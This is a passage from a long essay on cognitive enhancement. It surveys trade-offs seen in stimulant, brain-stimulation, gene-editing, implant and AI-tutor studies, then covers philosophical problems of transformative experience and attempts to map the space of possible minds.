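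In each puzzle, a screen showed 10 or 12 items with different weights and values. Participants had up to four minutes to choose the most valuable set that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. One obvious method, starting with the items worth most per kilogram, can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are one 6 kg item worth £12 and two 5 kg items worth £9 each. The 6 kg item is worth most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The two 5 kg items are the better choice, because together they are worth £18. Planning a delivery route is difficult in the same way, and trying combinations at random is a poor way to solve either problem.

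Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But they worked harder, moving items in or out of the knapsack about seven more times per puzzle on dextroamphetamine than on placebo, and about six more times on methylphenidate. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and could have been due to chance.

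Despite the extra work, people on the drugs ended up with slightly less valuable knapsacks, and they gained less value per move with all three drugs. Value per move makes the drugs look worse than they are, because it falls when someone keeps swapping items after finding a good set. The first full knapsack that people put together is better evidence, and on the drugs it had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing more haphazardly from the start.

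The drugs also affected people differently, which the averages don't show. Participants who gained more value per move than others on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, while those who gained less tended to rise above it. This reversal was mild for methylphenidate, which mostly made people more alike. The line Bowman's team fitted has a slope of −0.13, so someone 10 points above average on placebo would be only about 1.3 points below average on the drug.

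An inverted U could explain why the stronger participants lost and the weaker ones gained. It fits less well with the finding that participants who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, and vice versa. Both drugs increase dopamine activity, so people should respond to them similarly. With only forty participants, such comparisons between individuals are uncertain.

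Participants also took standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and the ability to stop an action. The drugs' effects on these tests did not predict their effects on the puzzles, so trials that use only short tests could miss a loss in complex problem-solving. But Bowman's team gave single doses to healthy young adults in the morning, and the results may not apply to a nurse at the end of a night shift.

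### What stimulants do to memory, attention and confidence

Other research is more favourable to the same drugs. The review *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning in healthy people, mainly on tests given after a delay, so the drugs may help the brain store what it has learned. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pooled analysis of randomised trials of methylphenidate. The analysis found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, which many users hope to improve.

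According to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, modafinil consistently improves attention in healthy people, whether or not they are short of sleep, but a review of 31 randomised trials found no significant change in memory. The drug seems to help weaker performers more than stronger ones, and it may impair creative and flexible thinking.

Colzato and colleagues describe another drawback, which users are unlikely to notice. Modafinil can restore sleep-deprived people's performance almost to normal, but they then overestimate how well they are performing. A surgeon on modafinil might operate better than an exhausted colleague but be worse at judging when to stop. This overconfidence also makes users' enthusiasm poor evidence that a drug works.

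Methylphenidate shows the trade-off between persistence and flexibility. It helps people hold on to what they have in mind but makes it harder for them to update it when circumstances change. This effect depends on the person, because earlier learning can reverse it.

Valium impairs memory if people take it before they learn something, but it can improve memory if they take it afterwards. This may be because the drug stops people from forming later memories that would have interfered with the new one. If so, the benefit and the loss have the same cause, and someone who took Valium after a lesson would remember the lesson better but the rest of the day worse.

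### Electric current and invented numbers

In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh deliberately looked for a loss. Their equipment, like the helmet Sally Adee tried, passed a weak current through the scalp. Gizmodo's *Boosting brain power comes at a price* reports that 19 volunteers learned by trial and error an invented number system in which a cylinder, for instance, stood for five.

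The researchers measured how well people learned the symbols' values and whether those values came to mind automatically. One way to test for automatic recall is to show two symbols of different sizes and ask which is physically larger. The values are irrelevant to the question, but people who can't help reading them will hesitate when the larger symbol stands for the smaller number.

Electrical current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, improved learning but made the knowledge less automatic, while current over part of the prefrontal cortex impaired learning but made the knowledge more automatic. Discomfort or distraction can't easily explain both results, because it should have impaired the same ability in both groups. Less automatic knowledge could also matter outside the laboratory, since a child who learns multiplication quickly but has to work out 7 × 8 every time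 will struggle with algebra.

The experiment is weak because its 19 people were spread over several groups, leaving only a handful in each. If two groups have six people each, a test will detect a difference of one standard deviation only about one time in three. When an experiment this small does find an effect, it is likely to overestimate it.

*Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (2010), an earlier experiment by Cohen Kadosh and others, makes the result harder to interpret. It also used invented numbers and current over the parietal cortex, with five people in each group. Current in one direction made people better at the task and their knowledge of the values more automatic, while current in the opposite direction made people worse at the task than those who received a sham treatment. According to a later review, *Understanding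 the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, the benefit was still there six months later. So parietal stimulation made number knowledge more automatic in one experiment and less automatic in the other. The difference may be due to the details of the stimulation or to chance.

Attempts to improve ordinary arithmetic have also had mixed results. *Low to No Effect* reports that a randomly varying current over the parietal cortex had no effect on adding two-digit numbers. *Anodal High-definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Left (but not Right) Parietal Cortex Facilitates Mental Arithmetic* (2024) found that stimulation helped only on the left side. In the 2010 experiment, stimulation helped when it excited the right side and damped the left. The experiments used different tasks and kinds of current, so their results don't directly contradict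 one another. But researchers can't yet predict when stimulation will help, so they probably can't predict what harm it will do either.

### Mice that learned faster

Genetic changes in animals allow a cleaner test, because experimenters can breed many animals that differ in one gene. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999), Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues made mice produce more of one component of the NMDA receptor in the front part of the brain. This receptor helps strengthen connections between nerve cells that are active together. The altered mice were better at recognising objects they had seen and at finding a hidden platform in a pool of water. They learned to fear a place where they had been shocked, and lost that fear sooner once the shocks stopped.

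Feng Wei and colleagues then tested how mice with the same alteration respond to pain, in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression* (2001). The mice responded normally to brief pain, but they reacted more strongly than ordinary mice after an injection that inflamed a paw. The receptor is involved in both learning and lasting pain, so a change intended to improve learning also affected lasting pain.

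Tang and two co-authors questioned whether the mice felt more pain, suggesting that they might simply be better at learning from it. A mouse that remembers its sore paw will protect it more carefully. If they are right, the stronger reaction is another sign of the enhancement rather than a drawback. Mice can't report, as people could, whether the pain is worse.

Anyone who tested the mice only in mazes would not have thought of either explanation. The case also suits the evolutionary test, since evolution should be able to produce a single genetic change of this kind. The absence of the change in wild mice is a reason to look for some harm it does, though that harm may never affect laboratory mice, which have plenty of food and no predators.

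### Implants that treat illness

The clearest human evidence that a brain implant can change more than it is meant to comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Some have electrodes that stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, to relieve tremor and stiffness. In *Hold Your Horses* (2007), Michael Frank and colleagues asked such patients to choose between options they had learned were more or less likely to be correct. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. The patients also slowed down with the stimulation off, but with it on they did not, and sometimes they even sped up.

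That comparison makes it likely that the current, rather than the disease, caused the hasty choices. Doctors have also reported wider changes in mood and personality after such operations, but the cause of these is harder to identify because the disease progresses, doctors reduce the patient's medication, and a person who can suddenly move freely again may behave differently for that reason alone.

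For most patients, steadier movement is probably worth some impulsiveness. A healthy person would have no tremor to relieve, so the same side effect would be harder to justify. Implants that let paralysed people control a cursor or produce speech are also meant to restore lost abilities. An implant that lets someone type at half the usual speed is a great success if they could not type at all, but it would be useless to most office workers. Success in trials of these implants is therefore weak evidence that implants can enhance healthy people, and the trials can't show what drawbacks an enhancement would have.

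### Pupils who lost their AI tutor

Tools outside the brain can have drawbacks too. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. A third group had only their books and notes.

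During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and the pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, apparently because many had let the chatbot do the work. The pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

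Pupils had a chatbot's help during practice, so only the exam measured what they had learned. The tutor version's large advantage in practice disappeared in the exam, but it avoided the loss seen with the ordinary chatbot. Both versions used the same AI model, GPT-4. The loss therefore came from how pupils used the ordinary chatbot, and better design removed most of it, so the trade-off was not an inevitable result of how the brain works.

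### Whether gains always bring losses

The strict zero-sum view goes well beyond this evidence. Conservation of energy, which its supporters sometimes cite, does not imply that total ability is fixed, because a person who learns a better method may do more with the same brain. Memory athletes spend many hours learning one such method, Shereshevsky's trick of placing images along a street, but there is no obvious reason why it should damage another ability. Brem, Fried and colleagues (2014), in *Is neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation a net zero-sum proposition?*, consider the zero-sum idea helpful only if researchers define its limits tightly.

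Trade-offs between abilities may exist within a person even though people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars than poor people, although money spent on a house can't also be spent on a car. To find out whether improving one ability weakens another, researchers have to change something in the same person, as Bowman's team did.

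Colzato and colleagues point out that experimenters may miss a loss because they never tested the affected ability, or because the change was too small to detect. Both problems are real, but a determined believer in trade-offs can use them to explain away every experiment that finds none. The claim that enhancement brings trade-offs is testable only if its supporters say in advance which ability will suffer, and by roughly how much.

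Testing more abilities for losses can also produce false ones. Suppose a drug has no side effects and researchers test 20 unrelated abilities, treating a result as significant if chance would produce it one time in 20. The probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Some false positives would look like benefits, but journal editors may be more interested in a paper reporting that a smart drug does hidden harm.

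Some enhancements appear to have few or no mental downsides. Colzato and colleagues report that physical exercise seems particularly effective at improving children's thinking, and it is hard to say which ability would suffer as a result. Learning to read changes the brain considerably, yet the experiment with 22 visual illusions found no sign that it altered how people saw them. These findings don't prove that exercise and reading have no downsides, but they do suggest that the size of a trade-off depends on the method, and that training which lets the brain adjust gradually may be safer than a drug that raises one chemical everywhere at once.

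The best-supported trade-offs are those with a known mechanism. Focusing on one thing means neglecting others, and altering a receptor that serves both learning and pain will affect both. Harari's example of a trade-off between discipline and compassion has no known mechanism, and none of these experiments measured compassion. A drug that increased persistence might make a soldier slower to notice a civilian's distress, and this loss of attention could be mistaken for a loss of feeling.

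Most of these experiments had too few people to test that idea properly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need almost 400 people on the drug and as many on a placebo. If each person took both, and scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.5, about 200 people would be enough, but Bowman's team had 40.

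## Why a changed mind is hard to judge in advance

Someone could know every effect an enhancement would have on her abilities and still not know how life with the altered mind would feel, or whether she would keep caring about the things she wants a better mind for. Philosophers have worked on both problems for decades, mostly with examples far from medicine, such as bats and vampires.

### What it is like to be a bat

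The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, chose bats because they are mammals, and so presumably have experiences, but perceive the world very differently from us. Most bats shriek and use the echoes to locate objects and detect their shape and motion. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic or catching insects in their mouth at dusk, but that reveals only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Imagination draws on a person's own experience, and Nagel thought that no adding to, subtracting from or rearranging of that experience would produce the experience of sonar.

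Nagel also considered someone who gradually turns into a bat. He argued that nothing in the person's present make-up would let them imagine the experiences of the later stages. If he is right, enhancing a person slowly doesn't help them foresee what their experiences will eventually be like.

People sometimes overstate what the argument proves. Nagel thought that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that mental events are physical events, could be true, but he called it a mistake to conclude that it must be false. He also accepted that we can say general things about a bat's mind, for instance that it feels some kind of pain, fear and hunger. In a footnote he allowed that understanding comes in degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects from the echoes of clicks or cane taps, and a person who knew what that was like might roughly imagine what a bat's sonar is like.

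We can sometimes judge an experience we can't imagine. We know that a bat in pain is badly off without knowing exactly how its pain feels. Deciding whether to have such an experience ourselves may be harder.

### Choosing a new sense

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about that kind of choice. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk published by Edge, Paul imagines that your friends have become vampires and urge you to join them. They praise their new senses, but when you ask for details they reply that "you have to become a vampire to know what it's like." Paul (2019) observes that you may know as much as any human can beforehand and still lack something vital to the choice.

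An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have known without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences, values or goals. Tasting durian probably won't change these, but having a child, Paul's main example, may be transformative in both ways.

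According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the difficulty comes from how decision theory tells people to choose. They should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

The value of an experience depends largely on what it is like. If the chooser can't know what it is like, she has no value to put into the formula.

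Take an invented example. Mira, a violinist, can have an implant that detects the Earth's magnetic field and gives her a new sense of it, unlike sight, hearing or touch. On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates her present life at 50. The surgeons say that the implant works nine times out of ten. When it fails, it leaves months of headaches, and she would rate that outcome at 40. If *v* is the value of life with the new sense, then

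expected value of the implant = 0.9*v* + 0.1 × 40 = 0.9*v* + 4.

This is more than 50 only if *v* is above about 51. The new sense might be as rewarding as music, making *v* 80, or like a noise that never stops, making *v* 20. The surgeons can refine their estimate of the failure rate, but they can't tell her which it would be.

Mira could guess how likely each value is. If she thinks 80 and 20 equally likely, the implant has an expected value of 49 and she should refuse it. If she gives 80 a probability of 55%, the expected value rises to 51.7 and she should accept. On Paul's view, she has no grounds for preferring either guess, so the calculation doesn't make her choice any less arbitrary.

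The argument has less force when a person's present state is terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rachel McKinnon's example of a trans person who is severely depressed and at risk of suicide. That person can rationally choose to transition without knowing what it will be like, because the alternative is so bad. Much the same is true of the depressed patients in Jerusalem who accepted brain electrodes. Healthy people considering an enhancement don't have this reason, but they may have practical ones. A mountain rescuer who wanted the magnetic sense to find her way in fog could judge it largely by whether it worked.

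### When preferences change too

The implant might also change what Mira wants. Suppose her string quartet now matters most to her, but with the new sense she would lose interest in rehearsals and spend months alone at sea. Suppose also that she knows all this and can quantify it, which is a generous assumption.

| | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No implant | 50 | 30 |
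| Implant | 35 | 80 |

Now she has every value she needs, and the two columns support opposite choices. If she has the operation, she will be glad of it, but the procedure may be what makes her glad, as Blackford argued about radical enhancement. Harari goes further, telling TIME that if people change their own desires, "we have no idea what they will want to do."

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, proposed in 2019 that people should weigh the preferences of all the selves who make up their life. If Mira gives her later self a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and her present self the rest, the implant scores

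35(1 − *w*) + 80*w* = 35 + 45*w*.

Without the implant she never acquires the later preferences, so only her present ones count and the score is 50. She should therefore have the operation if *w* is more than a third. (Pettigrew's full method also covers past selves and uncertainty about how preferences will change.)

Paul objects that this treats a future self like another person with a vote. Mira wants to know whether the life at sea would be good for her, and a method for settling disagreements between people may not tell her. The two selves may also use the scale differently. If the later Mira is more generous with her ratings, her 80 might equal only 45 on the scale Mira uses now. The implant would then score at most 45, and no weight would justify it. Pettigrew has suggested a way of matching the scales, but philosophers have not agreed that any such comparison works.

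The method also lacks data for a mind nobody has had. Pettigrew would use what happened to others who made the same choice to estimate how someone's preferences will change. If 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, people thinking of having a child could use that figure. Nobody could give Mira a similar figure if she were the first to have the implant.

### Asking people who have had the experience

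Other people's testimony can be useful even when it is vague. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but none can describe it. It would be reasonable to look. Paul answers that someone who looks because of their testimony is relying on other people's values, so the choice is not fully her own. That seems a minor drawback if the testimony is good, since people often accept a friend's word about a book or a city.

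There is evidence that people who have lived with a condition are often better judges of it than people who only imagine it. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. In a study he describes of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not shorten their lives at all in exchange for excellent health, and patients were willing to give up much less time than the people answering on their behalf had assumed. These findings also partly support Paul, because they show how badly people imagine a life they haven't lived.

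Testimony helps only if the people giving it are similar to the person choosing. The philosopher Sarah Moss considers a woman who plans to give birth without an epidural. If half of all women called childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who had no epidural did, the overall figure would mislead her. Cochlear implants, which give some deaf people access to sound, raise the same problem. An adult who has always been deaf can ask people who have an implant, but those who could once hear may have had a very different experience. Children ideally receive the implant before the age of three, so their parents have to decide, and the children can never compare growing up with an implant to growing up without one.

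People can also reason from experiences that resemble the new one. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a sensible guess about a yellow one. But a wholly new sense may not closely resemble any familiar one, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparison and imagination are both weakest in such cases. Nagel hoped that people could develop concepts for describing an experience to those unable to have it. He dismissed comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet", but thought that the structure of an experience might be easier to convey. For example, someone with the magnetic sense might explain that it has a direction and a strength, and say whether it fades with attention. That would tell Mira something about the sense, though perhaps not whether she would enjoy it.

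The first person to get the implant could not ask anyone who already had it about it. The second could ask only the first, who may have volunteered because they were unusually enthusiastic and whose preferences the implant may have changed.

Paul's solution is that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Mira could then have the implant out of curiosity, without pretending to know its value. But curiosity can't help her choose between two implants that would each give her a different new sense. Agnes Callard, a philosopher who raises this problem, prefers to see such choices as part of a longer effort. A beginner who wants to appreciate wine has only a vague idea of what she is aiming at, and learns to value it along the way. But she can learn from people who already love wine, whereas the first person with a new kind of mind would have no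 such teachers.

### Small and reversible steps

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought people may be unable to make such decisions rationally but can still make them reasonably, by making the change smaller and keeping it reversible. A couple can live together before they marry. Mira could start with a weak version of the implant that has an off switch, and turn it up slowly.

This is the most useful of the replies, because after a week Mira would know something about the sense that no expert could have told her. But an off switch might not restore her old preferences. Sally Adee longed for the electrodes for weeks after a short session with a borrowed helmet, and someone who had used an implant for ten years might refuse to turn it off because it had changed what she wanted.

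Small steps can also hide a large change. *Expanding transformative experience* (2019) argues that many transformations build up gradually over a long time. Suppose a device reduces a person's capacity for embarrassment by 5% a month. Each month feels much like the one before, but after 14 months less than half is left, because 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. By the fourteenth step, the person is less easily embarrassed than when they agreed to the first, and may see no problem.

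Comparing each stage with the starting point would help. Mira could write down beforehand what she would consider a reason to stop, and ask friends without the implant to watch for it. But their judgement would become less useful as her mind grew less like theirs. They could tell whether she had stopped playing the violin, but perhaps not whether what replaced it was better.

### Whether the same person survives, and whether anyone is there

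So far Mira has assumed that the later person would be her and would be conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider questions both assumptions in "Would You Survive a Merger with AI?" (*Nautilus*, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. If the later person isn't Mira, the life rated at 80 belongs to someone else, and a self-interested Mira has no reason to want it. If the later being isn't conscious, nobody enjoys that life.

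Schneider sets out several theories of what a person is, and they imply different limits on enhancement.

| Theory | What a person is | What an enhancement must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | memories and self-reflection, or the overall pattern of the mind | the pattern, even if chips replace brain tissue |
| Brain-based materialism | a particular body and brain | the biological material |
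| No-self view | nothing lasting | nothing, because there is no self to survive |

She concentrates on a form of the psychological theory that she calls patternism, which is popular among transhumanists. It identifies a person with the computations their brain performs. She draws her objection from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still in the scanner and still ill. The man and the android have the same pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so sharing a pattern is not enough to make them the same person. If a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, then Jake is the man who climbed out of the scanner, and people could not survive by copying their minds into computers.

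That is a strong argument against uploading, but it doesn't apply to Mira's implant, which makes no copy and leaves her in one continuous body. Schneider also warns that a person might cease to exist after too many changes to the same brain. This is harder to assess, because none of the theories in the table specifies how many changes are too many.

Her doubt about consciousness is also limited to certain enhancements. Nobody knows whether artificial parts can support experience. If they can't, replacing the brain regions responsible for consciousness with microchips would turn a person into what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves as before but feels nothing. A magnetic sensor that leaves those regions alone doesn't carry this risk. Asking a patient with such microchips would not help, because a zombie would also say that it felt fine, and any test for consciousness would have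 to account for this.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom is more hopeful. He thinks a great enough gain in any one of health, thought or emotion would make someone posthuman. People can't fully imagine such a life, but a child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love either. Adults may be similarly unable to understand emotions that no human brain can yet produce.

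His main argument is that the people who already have a capacity are the best judges of its value. Healthy ninety-year-olds usually want another year of life. He suggests that musically gifted people tend to work harder at improving their musicality than people without the gift. If people at the top of the human range still want more, it would be odd for all further gains to be worthless.

Bostrom admits that his evidence about gifted people is anecdotal and that they may be gifted partly because they wanted to be from the start. His argument is also an extrapolation, and like the predictions about IQ, it becomes less reliable the further it goes from known cases. A fine musician's wish to be slightly better is good evidence about being slightly better, but much weaker evidence about having a mind that hears music in a way no musician ever has.

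Bostrom's older argument rests on how much of the space of possible minds is unexplored. He illustrates it with a tribe that has always lived in a deep valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and comes back with news of plains, forests and the sea. But no human has seen posthuman life, even from a distance, as the sage saw the land beyond the ridge. The villagers could also send out a scout who would come back with the same mind, whereas becoming posthuman would change the scout's mind. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved his case, and he sets aside risks, side effects and social consequences, which are most of what worries Harari.

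He argues that gradual change can preserve what matters in survival. He thinks a person would most plausibly remain the same person if new capacities came slowly and without the loss of old ones, if the person freely and competently chose each step, and if memories, relationships and many basic desires remained. He compares this to growing up. Adults have far greater mental powers than infants, and although they have lost a few, such as the ability to learn a new language without an accent, nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for the child.

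This is a good reply to the claim that any large change destroys a person, because by that standard no child would survive into adulthood. It is a weaker answer to Paul, because Bostrom wants a competent choice at each step, and Paul doubts that people can make one when they don't know what the next step is like. The condition that no old capacity is lost may also be hard to meet, because experimenters have found trade-offs with drugs and implants. And children grow into a kind of mind that the adults around them already have and can judge. The first posthuman would have no such adults, which helps to explain why the philosopher Nicholas Agar would limit enhancement to modest changes.

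### Truths that no human can conceive

A posthuman might also understand things that we can't. Nagel noted that truths about infinite numbers existed before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. He believed there might also be facts that humans could never grasp, however long the species lasted.

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert pursues this possibility in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, reacts to its surroundings but can't form the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether some ideas are as far beyond humans as the idea of a question is beyond a paramecium. We could not even ask about such things, whereas we can ask what a particular dinosaur ate on the day it died, even though we can never find out.

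One reason for suspicion is that people extend their thinking mainly through language, which Wolpert considers "horribly limited". Mathematics ultimately relies on language too, so it may have the same limits. A person with enough paper and time can follow any exact set of rules step by step, which no paramecium can do, but may not understand the result. An optimist who cites this ability in reply is also assuming that exact rules can express every truth, which is part of what Wolpert doubts.

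Wolpert suspects that the language he writes in has limits, but he can't give an example of an inconceivable truth, because any truth he could describe would be conceivable. He considers the objection that this makes his idea resemble a conspiracy theory, whose believers expect a lack of evidence. Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than necessary, would then count against it. The objection is fair when someone uses inconceivable truths to explain a particular event, but less fair against the modest claim that human thought has limits, since the minds of all other known species seem to have them.

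His suggestions for finding out include neural prostheses (devices that extend the brain) and successors that humans might design. Suppose a woman with such a device said she had understood something no ordinary human could. If she managed to explain it to us, she would be wrong about our limits, but if she didn't, we could not easily tell her discovery from nonsense.

She could still use it to make predictions that ordinary scientists can check. A long run of correct predictions would be a reason to believe that she had understood something, even if nobody could follow her explanation. Nagel described a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about insects locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and weeks later finds a butterfly there. The person has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without any idea how that could be.

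But she might only be calculating faster than we can. To rule that out, other people would have to study her explanations for years and still fail to understand them, and even then a better teacher might make them clear. Experiments could therefore support the idea that some truths are inconceivable to humans, but they could not refute it, because failing to find such truths might only mean that nobody had built the right device. To run the experiment, someone would also have to accept a new kind of mind before anyone could tell them what it was like.

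## Attempts to map the space of possible minds

The first person to receive a new kind of mind would have nobody to ask about it, but she might learn from existing minds that resemble it. Someone considering a magnetic sense, for example, could study how migrating birds use theirs. She would need to know which minds are alike and in what respects. Several researchers have tried to map these similarities. They choose a few properties, treat each as an axis, and place people, animals and machines along it. Biologists call such a diagram a morphospace and use it to see which combinations of traits exist and which don't.

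### Designs and niches

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), Sloman proposed mapping this space by surveying what different minds can do and then finding out which designs explain those capacities. He thought some differences between minds are abrupt, so he denied that minds form a smooth continuum. He also thought it a mistake to look for a single line dividing things with minds from things without.

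Sloman uses "design" to mean the way a system organises information, whatever it is made of. A programmer similarly describes a chess program in terms of moves and plans rather than transistors. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists fifteen properties that Sloman used to compare designs. They include whether a mind takes one step at a time or many at once, and whether it can put off a goal or model what others are thinking. Another is whether it has motives about its own motives, as a smoker does who wishes she didn't want to smoke.

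*An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (Sloman, 2010) pairs the space of designs with a space of niches. A niche is the set of requirements that a mind has to meet, such as a bee's need to find flowers and return to the hive. Different designs can suit the same niche, and a design that works well in one niche may fail in another. For instance, a brain that uses a lot of energy is better suited to a place where food is plentiful than to one where it is scarce. One therefore can't say that an enhancement improves a mind without specifying the niche.

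Sloman would leave consciousness off the map because he thinks the concept is too confused for science. For example, a sleepwalker who opens a door must have seen the handle, and most people would say that seeing requires consciousness. But they would also say that a sleepwalker is asleep, and so unconscious. Sloman proposes replacing the question of whether something is conscious with many questions about what it can do.

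A program that checks whether two stored numbers are equal is examining its own state, so on a loose definition of introspection, almost every program introspects. Sloman's stricter definition requires a part of the system that runs alongside the others, observes them and keeps lasting descriptions of what they are doing, such as "this problem is harder than the last one". An engineer could check whether a robot has such a part.

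Critics can object that a complete list of capacities would still leave out whether the system feels anything. Sloman replies that once scientists have explained every other fact about human minds, nothing about consciousness will be left to explain. He also proposes a test for any theory of the human mind, which is that it should describe one initial design that can develop into either someone who finds consciousness deeply mysterious or someone who thinks the mystery is a muddle. He says that no existing proposal comes close to passing, and that researchers still lack good concepts for describing and comparing designs.

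### How human and how conscious

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up Sloman's phrase but included consciousness in his map. His essay *Conscious exotica* (RealClearBooks, 2020) opens with the minds of crows, octopuses and creatures that might have evolved on Earth under other conditions. It plots capacity for consciousness against likeness to humans. A brick scores close to zero on both, and a person scores high on both. A highly conscious being very unlike us would fall in the corner Shanahan calls "conscious exotica".

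The diagram is easy to grasp, but likeness to humans is a poor axis for comparing other minds with one another. An octopus and a chess program might be equally unlike us and have almost nothing in common, just as two towns can each be 100 miles from London and 200 miles apart. A talk synopsis published by AISB (2026), a British society for artificial intelligence research, recommends mapping the properties of minds without giving priority to the human one. Otherwise, according to the synopsis, people risk treating AI as human and devaluing human thought as a mechanical process.

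Consciousness may also need more than one axis. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) suggests that it has several aspects that occur together in humans but could occur separately in a machine. For instance, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer.

Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton made a similar proposal for animals in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020). They suggest five dimensions:

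- perceptual richness, or how much detail an animal experiences through each sense
- evaluative richness, or how finely its experience varies between good and bad
- unity, or how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view
- temporality, or how far its experiences join up over time, including memories of the past and plans for the future
- selfhood, or its awareness of itself as distinct from the world

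On this scheme, it makes little sense to ask whether a jay is more conscious than an octopus. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, so they may score highly on temporality. An octopus might have rich perceptions but less unity, because its arms are partly autonomous and contain more nerve cells than its central brain. According to TED's *Want to know what aliens will be like*, an octopus's experience may differ most from ours in the feeling of owning a body and seeing from one point of view, which people take for granted because it is always there. The five dimensions describe what an animal's consciousness is like if it has any, and scientists still need ways to measure them.

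### Nested regions and numbered programs

Other writers have focused more on the size of the space. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a map of possible minds on which all humans fit in one small dot. Around the dot is a region of minds smarter than ours but still recognisably people, and around that a region of minds that such people might grow into. Most of the map lies outside all three. Yudkowsky says that two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia, so it is a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do as if they were one kind of thing.

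He supports this by counting possible descriptions. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion descriptions that are a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) long. If each describes a mind, any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true.

The number of possible minds is a good reason to distrust generalisations from human psychology, but some claims hold for every mind. For example, no mind can be certain which of a hundred sealed envelopes contains the largest number without some information about each of them. And even if some possible mind has a perfect memory and no drawbacks, it doesn't follow that anyone could turn a human mind into it.

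Yampolskiy treats minds as software. If a computer could accurately simulate any mind, then every mind corresponds to a program, which is a string of ones and zeros and therefore a number. He then proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with one whose favourite number is 7 and making copies whose favourites are 8, 9, and so on for ever. The proof works, but it relies on counting two minds as different when almost nobody would care about the difference, so it is not evidence that the space contains much variety.

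The numbering is also a poor guide to which minds are alike. Changing one digit of a program can stop it working, so the program next to a brilliant mind on the list may not be a mind. No one could go through the list and label the minds either. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Researchers can still study particular programs or observe them running for a limited time.

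Yampolskiy also argues that humans can never fully understand some minds, because a human brain has a finite number of possible states and some minds have many more. This is true if understanding a mind means representing each of its states separately. But people often understand a large system through a short rule, just as a child who has learned to add knows how to find far more sums than her brain could store.

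The Czech scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggested giving every conceivable ability its own axis, so that each intelligence is a single point. This avoids having to decide which abilities matter, but the map would be almost empty whatever minds were like. Just thirty abilities, each either present or absent, give more than a billion combinations. Even if a million animal species each had a different combination, 99.9% of the combinations would be unoccupied.

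### Slime moulds, insects and robots

In *Cognition spaces*, a more detailed attempt, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) avoid this by drawing three separate spaces, each with only three axes. They define cognition broadly, as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. This lets them compare cells, brains and machines without first deciding which of them really think.

| Space | Axes | Examples | Gap |
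|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly systems without neurons | spatial, computational and developmental complexity | bacteria, slime moulds, living robots built from animal cells | large regions where no known system belongs |
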